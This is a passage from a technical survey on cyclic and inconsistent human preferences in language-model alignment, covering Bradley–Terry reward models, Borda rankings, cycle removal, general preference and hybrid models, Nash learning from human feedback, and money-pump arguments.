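This Bradley–Terry loss is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the rewards are equal. When the rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.127 if people preferred the answer with the higher reward and 2.127 if they preferred the other one.

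Developers then use the rewards to train the language model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that, in the ideal result, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Only differences between rewards affect the new probabilities, and a small τ magnifies their effect.

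The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

### A cycle of three answers

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693. Predicting 70% for each winner would give 0.611, the lowest possible loss for these data, but no set of rewards can produce those three predictions together. Equal rewards give the next stage of training no basis for favouring any of the three answers.

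If nobody compares A with C, the model can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. The two gaps add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C with a probability of 84.5%, while the true probability is 30%.

The developers could not detect the error from their data. The training loss is 0.611, the lowest possible, and a test on new comparisons of the same two pairs would give the same result. On comparisons of A with C, the loss would be 1.36, about twice that of a model that always predicts 50%.

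The table shows what happens between these two cases and beyond them.

| A–C comparisons for every 100 of A–B and 100 of B–C | Ranking | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 84.5% |
| 50 | A, B, C | 60.0% |
| 100 | All tied | 50.0% |
| 200 | C, B, A | 42.0% |

We can produce any of the six possible orders by comparing one of the three pairs more or less often than the other two. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the percentages in the table already assume unlimited comparisons.

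The next stage of training can turn a modest error into a large one. With a gap of 1.69 and τ = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of producing A rather than C by about 23 million, even though most people prefer C.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

If the data are unlimited and contain every pair of answers equally often, the learned rewards rank the answers by Borda count, the sum of an answer's chances of beating each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues published this theorem in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates it.

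To see why, consider the rewards that minimize the loss. A small change to any one of them can't lower the loss further, so the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For answer x, this means that

the sum of P(x beats y) over all other answers y = the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the same answers.

The left side is x's Borda count, and the right side is the model's predicted total for x. If r(x) is higher than r(z), the model predicts that x does better than z against each of the other answers and that x beats z more than half the time. So x has the higher predicted total, and therefore the higher Borda count.

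A reward model would therefore rank the four options from the previous section in the Borda order C, A, D, B, which contradicts the transitive core. The rewards are also so close together that the model gives C a 52% chance of beating A, although the actual figure is 92%.

### Annotators with different preferences

The choice of pairs can determine the ranking even when there is no cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model but have different rewards. The paper focuses on direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the loss used for reward models to the language model itself, without a separate reward model, but its conclusions also apply to reward models.

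In one of their examples, half of the annotators belong to each of two types.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Together, the annotators prefer answer 2 over answer 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, answer 2 over answer 3 in 52%, and answer 1 over answer 3 in 57%. These majorities give the consistent order 2, 1, 3. But if answer 3 makes up 4% of the sampled answers instead of 2%, with the rest split equally between the other two, answer 1 moves to the top. It wins more of its comparisons with answer 3 than answer 2 does, so it gains more when there are more of them.

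Fitting a single reward can also favour an answer that nobody likes very much. In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, since it narrowly beats each of the others. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in rewards estimated from a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. A middling answer ranked first by Borda count, while "not at all likely" ranked first by average reward. The Borda winner also changed when they changed how often each answer was sampled.

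Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural target, but they show that it can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. If every type of annotator judges every pair, there is a loss function that finds the right answer given enough data. It uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss for direct training can use the rest and still find the right answer.

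Agreement is informative because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that an annotator chooses x over y are the exponential of the gap between that annotator's rewards for x and y. If the annotators answer independently, the odds that they all choose x rather than all choosing y are the exponential of the sum of their gaps. In the example, the reward for answer 2 minus the reward for answer 1 is −5 for the first type and 6 for the second, which add up to 1. When the two types agree, they therefore choose answer 2 about 2.7 times as often as answer 1. But they agree in only 0.9% of comparisons, so the method would discard nearly all the data on this pair.

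*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that developers can't tell from pairwise choices which types of annotator exist. To find out, they need people to rank at least three answers. For example, the three snack eaters' pooled comparisons could also come from one person with a stable cycle. Asking each person to rank all three snacks would distinguish the two cases.

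### Training on the transitive core

Developers could use the transitive core to avoid arbitrary rankings in two ways. They could train one reward model on only the comparisons in the core, or they could accept a set of reward functions that agree on those comparisons but may disagree on others.

The first approach can leave some answers out of the training data entirely, as it does with the first and last of the ten answers in the earlier example with one reversed pair. The model would still score those two answers, because it scores any text, but their scores would depend on how it generalizes from other answers. Training on the core therefore doesn't teach the model which pairs the core leaves undecided.

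The fitted rewards may even contradict the core. In the earlier example, the consistent order is A, B, C, but a Bradley–Terry model puts B first, as the Borda rule does.

We could prevent this by recording only the winner of each pair and ignoring how often it won. The loss then approaches zero only if the rewards follow the core's order. But widening the gaps between rewards always lowers the loss, so the size of a gap no longer shows how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same tendency in DPO when the preferences in the data are deterministic, and explain that identity preference optimization counters it by aiming for a fixed gap.

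The second approach leaves unranked any pair of answers that the core does not rank. Developers would train several reward models that all respect the core but differ elsewhere, and treat one answer as better than another only if all the models agree. This resembles the set of absolute discount functions that Nishimura derives from inconsistent choices over time. Training a language model would still require a rule for cases where the reward models disagree. One option is to maximize the lowest reward, as in the pessimistic rule that Chambers and Echenique consider for discount rates, but this requires a common scale for the rewards.

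Many datasets don't contain enough comparisons for either approach. The human judgements that Yu and colleagues use to test their judges cover about 650 questions with two answers each. Without a third answer to the same question, no comparison can conflict with another, so the core keeps everything. Collecting ten answers to each question would make conflicts visible, but covering every pair would take 45 comparisons per question.

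Missing comparisons also cause problems. If nobody compares A with C, the core excludes A–B and B–C too, as we saw earlier. A looser rule that drops only contradicted comparisons would keep both pairs, but any rewards that fit them must place A above C, which repeats the mistake in the first row of the earlier table.

Errors are another obstacle. Suppose ten answers have a true ranking and annotators err independently in 20% of comparisons, the rate estimated earlier from repeated judgements. The core would remove most of the errors, but on average it would keep only about 14 of the 45 comparisons, and about 5% of those would be wrong.

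Nearly all of this improvement comes from answers that are far apart in the ranking. If two answers are neighbours, each of the other eight is either better than both or worse than both. Each of those eight creates a conflict with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, whether or not people judged the neighbours correctly. The comparison between the neighbours therefore survives with a probability of 0.84⁸, or about 25%, and 20% of the surviving comparisons between neighbours are still wrong. A reward model trained on this data could learn to tell good answers from bad ones, but the data would do little to help it tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

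### Removing cycles before training

No published work seems to train a model on the transitive core. Several groups remove cycles from preference data, but they discard much less of the data.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, asked GPT-4o to compare ten answers to each question. GPT-4o's choices contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Their method adds up the preferences of several judges and uses a fast approximation to find and remove a minimum feedback arc set, weighted by preference strength.

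Yu and colleagues find groups of answers connected by cycles, rank the answers within each group by their number of wins, and discard the judgements that disagree with this ranking. This leaves about 80% of the data. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove cycles during reinforcement learning. At each step, a judge compares several new answers to the same question. An algorithm then orders the answers and deletes the comparisons that contradict the order. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

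For the ten answers with one reversed pair, the core keeps only 28 of the 45 comparisons. Yu and colleagues' method would keep 42, because the top two answers tie on wins and so do the bottom two.

| Study | Measure | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Average score on five benchmarks when choosing the best of ten answers | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Agreement of a trained judge with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
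| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Score of a trained model on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 51.6 | 52.9 |

The gains are small. The 1.3-point difference in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' test is about twice its standard error over five training runs. HodgeRank, which fits scores without deleting any comparisons, reached 52.5.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the answers that their method ranked first. Both improved more than models trained on randomly chosen answers or on the longest ones. But no comparison used the same three judges with the cycles left in, so the improvement may come from combining the judges rather than from removing cycles.

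Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgements. After Yu and colleagues trained a judge on the filtered data, the share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts for their judge. The most accurate prompt (85.7%) also produced the most cycles (6.7% of sets of four answers), while the least accurate (76.8%) produced the fewest (2.3%). The least accurate prompt led the judge to declare more ties, which can't form a cycle under the study's definition.

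All three methods assume that cycles come from errors. Hu and colleagues prove that if each judge independently errs in fewer than half of comparisons, their method almost certainly recovers the true order with enough judges. For ten answers, an error rate of 20% and a 95% chance of success, their formula requires 167 judges. The formula greatly overestimates the number needed, which a direct calculation puts at about 21, but their experiments used only three. Judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, would also violate the independence assumption.

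Deleting part of a real cycle does harm. Suppose an algorithm breaks the cycle of A, B and C by deleting the comparisons between A and C. The remaining data are the same data that led the reward model to give A an 84.5% chance of beating C. Keeping the whole cycle would at least have produced a tie between them. Chawla and colleagues found that language models violate strong stochastic transitivity more than noise would explain, which is a reason for caution about deleting comparisons, although those violations need not be cycles.

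### Feedback that changes over time

People can also change their minds between rounds of feedback. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

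On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed them more often when they found the choice difficult. If we treat the changes as independent errors, the transitive core would work much better at the low end of this range. With ten options and an error rate of 6%, it would keep about 31 of 45 comparisons, and only about 1% of those would be wrong.

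But some of the changes don't look like random errors. Many participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, such as the years of life a patient would gain. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. Keswani and colleagues point out that relying on fewer features could reflect fatigue or a more settled view, and that choices alone don't show which.

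These changes made people's choices harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model for each participant. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules both changed a lot than for people whose answers and rules were both stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more time passed after training.

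Keswani and colleagues didn't measure cycles, but pooling sessions could create them. Someone whose ranking changes from week to week may be consistent within each week and still produce a cycle when we combine the weeks, as the three snack eaters do. Using only the latest week would give a full ranking. That choice makes sense if the person has thought further about the question, but not if they were just tired. It would help to record when people made each comparison and to ask them why their answers changed.

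### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Developers can try to infer a reward function from what people do instead of asking them to compare options. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and most of its methods assume that people discount the future exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption is false.

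In the main example, a person can buy a gym membership, then exercise, and then get the benefit, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would prefer to go home.

The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this reversal. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership expecting to use it, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys it, like the player in Ok and Masatlioglu's model who takes future choices into account. All three have the same rewards, but someone who sees the sophisticated person go straight home might wrongly conclude that this person doesn't value exercise.

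Skalse and Abate assume that people act somewhat randomly but are more likely to choose better actions. This makes inference easier, because how often people choose each action shows how much better it is than the others. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of such behaviour usually don't determine the rewards well enough to work out what someone with a different discount function should do.

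Suppose a student deciding whether to study today multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5. Studying might give a reward of −6 today and 10 tomorrow, which the student values at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. Or it might give −1 today and nothing tomorrow, which the student also values at −1. The student would behave the same way in both cases. But an AI assistant that multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.9 would value studying at 3 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it should recommend studying only in the first.

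Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting with a limited number of steps, whatever the true rewards, unless the assistant and the person discount the first step by the same factor. Even if they do, it still arises in some settings when the person's discounting isn't exponential.

Their model gives each delay a single weight, so it can represent changes of plan like the one at the gym but not the cycles that relative discounting allows. Direct questions about dated rewards avoid part of the problem because the person asking knows the amounts. If utility is proportional to money, a student who prefers $6 today to $10 tomorrow must multiply tomorrow's rewards by less than 0.6. With enough such answers, we could work out the relative discount function, and from it the set of absolute discount functions, without guessing whether the student is resolute,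 naive or sophisticated.

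## Can a system be trained on the cyclic preferences themselves?

Because a reward model can't represent a cycle, some researchers prefer to keep the cycles and give up the single score. This requires a model that predicts each comparison directly and a training goal other than maximizing reward.

We can illustrate both with a cycle in which people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 70%.

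### Models that can represent a cycle

The simplest approach is to give a language model two answers together and train it to predict which one people prefer. This can capture any pattern of preferences, including cycles, but the model has to be run on every pair, which means 4,950 runs for 100 answers. Its prediction can also change when the two answers swap places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their *general preference model*. It reads each answer once and gives it several numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version, answer i gets a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

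aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

The formula is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping i and j reverses its sign. CloseSort uses the same formula for tables of rank two. The pairs (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C reproduce the example. For A over B, the formula gives 1 × 2.20 − 0 × 0 = 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 90%.

Larger versions give each answer several pairs of numbers and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the model can fit any table of log-odds.

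They tested the model on cycles they constructed from ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. It correctly predicted every comparison in all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so this result was nearly inevitable. It shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

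The model still needs data on every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model can use two numbers per answer to fit the comparisons of A with B and B with C perfectly, and still predict any probability that A beats C. The prediction then depends on how the network generalizes from other answers.

### Adding a reward to the cyclic part

The smallest version of the general preference model can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. In the example, 0.12 times A's pair of numbers, plus 0.25 times B's and 0.64 times C's, is (0, 0) apart from rounding. A fourth answer's scores against A, B and C, weighted the same way, must also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

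The *hybrid reward-cyclic model* of Huang and colleagues deals with this by adding an ordinary reward:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Here vᵢ is the vector for answer i and W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the last term, which is the cyclic one, has the same form as the general preference model. An answer that beats every other answer gets a high reward. The cyclic term can't cancel a high enough reward, because the model scales each vector to length 1.

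The idea resembles HodgeRank, which splits comparisons into scores and a cyclic remainder. In the example, the rewards would be 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in rewards | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

Huang and colleagues also state a theorem that, however many numbers the general preference model gives each answer, there is some cycle it cannot fit together with a dominant answer. But their proof fixes the numbers for the members of the cycle in advance. If those numbers can change, their own construction with four numbers per answer fits both the same cycle and a dominant answer. In the example, we can give A, B and C the same second pair, (1, 0), and give the new answer the pairs (0, 0) and (0, −1). The new answer then has log-odds of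 1 of beating each of the others.

So the proof shows only that a dominant answer may not fit if the other numbers stay fixed. The hybrid may still learn such patterns more easily. On data that Huang and colleagues constructed with a cycle and a dominant answer, the hybrid identified the dominant answer sooner and reached higher final accuracy than a general preference model with four numbers per answer.

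In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) describe an earlier model of the same form, the 2016 Blade-Chest model, which adds a difference between two scores to a skew-symmetric term. They report that it improved only modestly on Bradley–Terry when it used few dimensions.

### Why these models are harder to fit

The Bradley–Terry model has a concave log-likelihood, so an algorithm that keeps improving the scores can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that describes each option by its own parameters can have a concave log-likelihood and also represent a cycle.

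Let f(x, y) be the probability that an option with parameters x beats one with parameters y. If log f is concave, the model cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half. Concavity then implies that f is also above one half at the average of the three pairs of parameters. But each option appears once as the winner and once as the loser, so the two entries of the average pair are equal, and f must be exactly one half when an option is compared with itself.

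This matters less for language models than for sports statistics, because a neural network's training problem isn't concave in its weights even when the network outputs a single reward.

### A mixture that no rival beats

Once we can predict every comparison, we still have to decide which answers the system should give. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed choosing the distribution π that solves

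max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

P(π beats π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from the rival distribution π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and try to have theirs preferred. Voting theorists call this distribution a maximal lottery.

In the example, the equilibrium gives A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. Each answer's probability is proportional to how far the comparison between the *other* two is from 50%. This distance is 10 percentage points for B and C, 20 for C and A, and 40 for A and B.

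To check this, we can calculate how each answer does against the mixture:

- A wins with probability 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.5.
- B wins with probability 1/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.6 = 0.5.
- C wins with probability 1/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.4 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Any rival mixture is an average of these three, so it also wins exactly half the time.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would rank the answers in Borda order, with A at 1.2, C at 1.1 and B at 0.7. If training then maximized the reward without a penalty, the system would always answer A, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time.

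The result also depends on how we measure the strength of a preference. Zhang and colleagues maximize the average log-odds instead of the win rate, which makes their objective an instance of Fishburn's bilinear preferences. The weights in the example would then be about 12%, 25% and 64%.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, each of three groups has one strong preference, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the probabilities change to 32%, 32% and 36%. Maximizing a reward would always give the first answer with the original shares and the second answer after the change.

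### Training towards the equilibrium

In practice, developers keep the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition the equilibrium must then satisfy. This condition is the earlier formula for training on a reward, with each answer's reward replaced by its win rate against the equilibrium itself.

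Training has to approach the solution in steps because these win rates depend on it. In the Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the current model generates one answer and a blend of the current and original models generates the other. The first answer's reward is the predicted probability that it beats the second.

Other methods train the model against itself. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current model. Zhang's and Huang's groups each prove that the *average* of all the models from a similar procedure approaches the equilibrium. But they test the latest model, usually after only three rounds, and it may still be moving around the cycle. Nash-MD's latest model does converge to the penalized equilibrium, at least in theory.

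*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) replaces the game with a sequence of revisions. From the current answer x, the system draws a new answer y with probability proportional to y's original probability times exp(U(x,y)), where U(x,y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating this step leads to a stable distribution.

The table applies their method to the example. It assumes that the three answers start out equally likely and that U is the log-odds.

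| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to the average log-odds | 47.9% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Markov chain, one step | 42.7% | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| Markov chain, two steps | 35.6% | 21.8% | 42.6% |
| Markov chain, long run | 36.5% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Nash equilibrium with the same penalty | 36.6% | 18.9% | 44.5% |

The first step favours A, as the reward does, and the second moves C to the top. Koriyama and Liang prove that whenever preferences are close to transitive, the first step nearly matches reward-based training and the second adds almost all the effect of the cycles. The Markov chain and the Nash equilibrium also nearly match in that case. If real preferences are close to transitive, developers may need only two rounds of training.

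### How often would the equilibrium be a mixture?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium gives a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by majority. Otherwise, the equilibrium randomizes among at least three answers. The paper also calculates how likely it is that one answer beats all the others.

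The paper assumes that each labeller has a consistent ranking, drawn at random from a *Luce model*. Every answer has a positive weight. The labeller's top answer is drawn with probability proportional to its weight, the second is drawn from the rest in the same way, and so on. With at least three labellers and n answers, the probability that the majority preferences contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as n grows. The probability that one answer beats all the others shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n with three labellers and like 1/n with any even number, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three labellers, going from 100 answers to 10,000 would make the existence of such an answer about ten times less likely.

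These results require the weights to stay within fixed bounds, so no answer can be far worse than the rest. The Luce model also weakens the case against rewards. In this model, the probability that a random labeller prefers answer i to answer j is the weight of i divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. If all the weights differ, majority preferences over any fixed set of answers would almost certainly form a consistent order with enough labellers. The cycles in this model come from asking a few people about a great many answers, so they don't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

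### Random answers and divided groups

People may object to an assistant choosing its answer by lottery, as the equilibrium can require, because two users with the same medical question could get different advice. Defenders can reply that language models already sample their answers, and that the equilibrium randomizes only when every answer loses to some other answer. It also gives no weight to answers outside the top cycle, which excludes a bad answer that loses to all the good ones.

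Even so, the weights can behave oddly. Suppose people come to prefer A to B 100% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. The equilibrium weights for A, B and C become 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, so A's share falls from 14.3% to 12.5% because it has become more popular. C gains because it beats A.

The equilibrium also doesn't always protect minorities. *Statistical Impossibility* includes an example with four answers, where the fourth beats the others with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium always gives the fourth answer, even though nearly half the population prefers each alternative to it.

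Horwitz and colleagues object that average win rates hide disagreement. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of beating a rival in every group of users, while another has a 90% chance in half the groups and a 30% chance in the rest. Both average 60%, so the equilibrium treats them alike. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as low win rates in some groups or against some rival answers. They report better safety results with no significant loss in the overall win rate. Their method still requires someone to choose how much extra weight bad outcomes get.

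Koriyama and Liang instead criticize the Nash approach as too pessimistic, because it optimizes against the worst possible rival, although a deployed assistant usually has no opponent. Their Markov chain depends only on which answers would improve on the current one.

Training takes less computation than it first appears, because the general preference model and the hybrid process each answer only once, and self-play trains one language model instead of two. But each round requires new answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, generate five answers to every prompt in each of three rounds.

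### Do the gains come from cycles?

Models that can represent cycles score higher on standard tests. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which measure how well a model picks good answers. The table shows the best average score for each kind.

| Base model and test | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
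|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

These gains are small, and the comparison slightly favours the newer models, because there were two settings to choose from for each of them and only one for Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues had reported that the general preference model led Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points with Gemma-2B on RewardBench, but in Huang and colleagues' test the lead was only 1.2 points. Huang and colleagues also emphasize that the hybrid beat the best rival by 0.98 points, with both base models, on questions with several correct answers. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is probably a single question.

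More importantly, these tests measure whether models can separate good answers from bad ones. A model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every question right, so the gains can't come from cycles in the test. The extra numbers may instead make the model more flexible. Huang and colleagues also found that the numbers in the hybrid's cyclic part don't average to zero, which they would if that part were purely cyclic. They accept that this part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

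Training language models with these preference models has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. In all 12 comparisons, the general preference model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry but also to longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower than Bradley–Terry's in 10 of the 12.

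Huang and colleagues got their best results from a schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight than normal. The first round doubles the weight of the reward part and leaves out the cyclic part. By the third and last round, the cyclic part has only 42% of its normal weight. With Llama-3.1-8B as the preference model, this schedule reached a length-corrected win rate of 41.9%. The hybrid with constant weights and Bradley–Terry with ordinary self-play both reached 40.6%, and the reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, reached 38.7%.

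A direct test would check whether the cyclic part predicts stable cycles in people's own judgements, for sets of answers that it hasn't seen.

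## Is there a true ranking behind inconsistent choices?

Nishimura presents the transitive core as a way to infer what a person really prefers. If the person has a complete and transitive ranking but sometimes chooses against it by mistake, they still have a view about any two options the core leaves uncompared, but their choices don't reveal it. Every complete ranking that agrees with the core is a candidate for the true one. For a strict cycle of three options, the candidates are all 13 possible rankings, counting those with ties. The true ranking may not be among the candidates, because the core keeps any mistake that never causes an inconsistency.

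The assumption is easiest to accept when something besides the person's choices shows which option is better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, generally reject such assumptions but make an exception for cases like household energy. Some suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake, since people would rather pay less for the same thing. In the money example, nothing besides the person's choices shows which of the three dated sums is better. To call that cycle a mistake, we need a reason to think cycles are irrational in themselves, and the best-known reason is the money pump.

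### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone negotiating for a university job in 1955. The dean has three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate will give up $500 for a more prestigious title, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they won't give up $1,000, so they prefer C to A. They start with A, and the dean makes three offers:

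1. The candidate can swap A for C if they pay $20. They accept.
2. They can swap C for B for another $20. They accept.
3. They can swap B for A for another $20. They accept.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. They can foresee that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A and a loss of $60. So they accept only the first offer, paying $20 for a contract they prefer to the one they had.

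Gustafsson describes another money pump that works even on people with foresight. The dean first offers to end the meeting and let the candidate keep A if the candidate pays $20. If they refuse, the dean offers to swap A for B for free, and if they refuse again, to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C, because they prefer it to A. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the first offer is a choice between ending up with B and paying $20 to keep A. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

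*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) had already described a pump that works on people with foresight. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) objects that the usual reasoning assumes people would act rationally even after an irrational choice. The dean's second scheme doesn't need this assumption, because accepting is the rational choice at each offer and ends the meeting.

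The candidate could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality doesn't require people to stick to plans. Gustafsson thinks rationality forbids sticking to a plan like this one. At the third offer, the candidate would have to keep A while preferring C. If making the plan has led them to prefer A, they avoid exploitation only because their preferences are no longer cyclic.

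Perhaps the candidate cares about not paying for something they could have had for free. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because the free option is already gone when the candidate decides whether to pay. Gustafsson acknowledges that this restricts what people may care about, as well as how their preferences fit together. Someone who rejects the restriction can keep their cyclic preferences and refuse to pay.

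Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which preference to give up, since reversing any one of the three would protect the candidate. It also shows only that the candidate *should* have a consistent ranking, whereas Nishimura assumes that they already have one.

The core leaves all three contracts uncompared, which offers weaker protection. The candidate could swap A for B, and then B for A minus $20, without accepting a contract they consider worse than the one they hold. But they wouldn't have to make the second swap, so the dean couldn't count on the money. Gustafsson uses cases like this, together with further assumptions, to argue that rational preferences must be complete as well as transitive.

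### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner agent whose choices are distorted by psychological faults. Psychologists can explain many of the supposed faults, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

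In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already owned the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who eats at a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. To find Joe's true preference, we might ask what he would choose with full information, unlimited attention and intelligence, and perfect self-control. This improved Joe would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he might still have no way to decide which matters more, and then taking whichever is at the front would not be an error of reasoning. If we insist that a rational person must have a fixed preference, the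 improved Joe might have to invent one, and the ordinary Joe wouldn't have had it all along.

Nishimura records wavering like Joe's between cake and fruit as indifference. Suppose Joe also wavers between fruit and a biscuit but always takes cake over the biscuit. The transitive core then ranks cake strictly above fruit. On Nishimura's assumption, this ranking is evidence of what Joe really prefers, but if Infante and colleagues are right, Joe may have had no true preference between the two.

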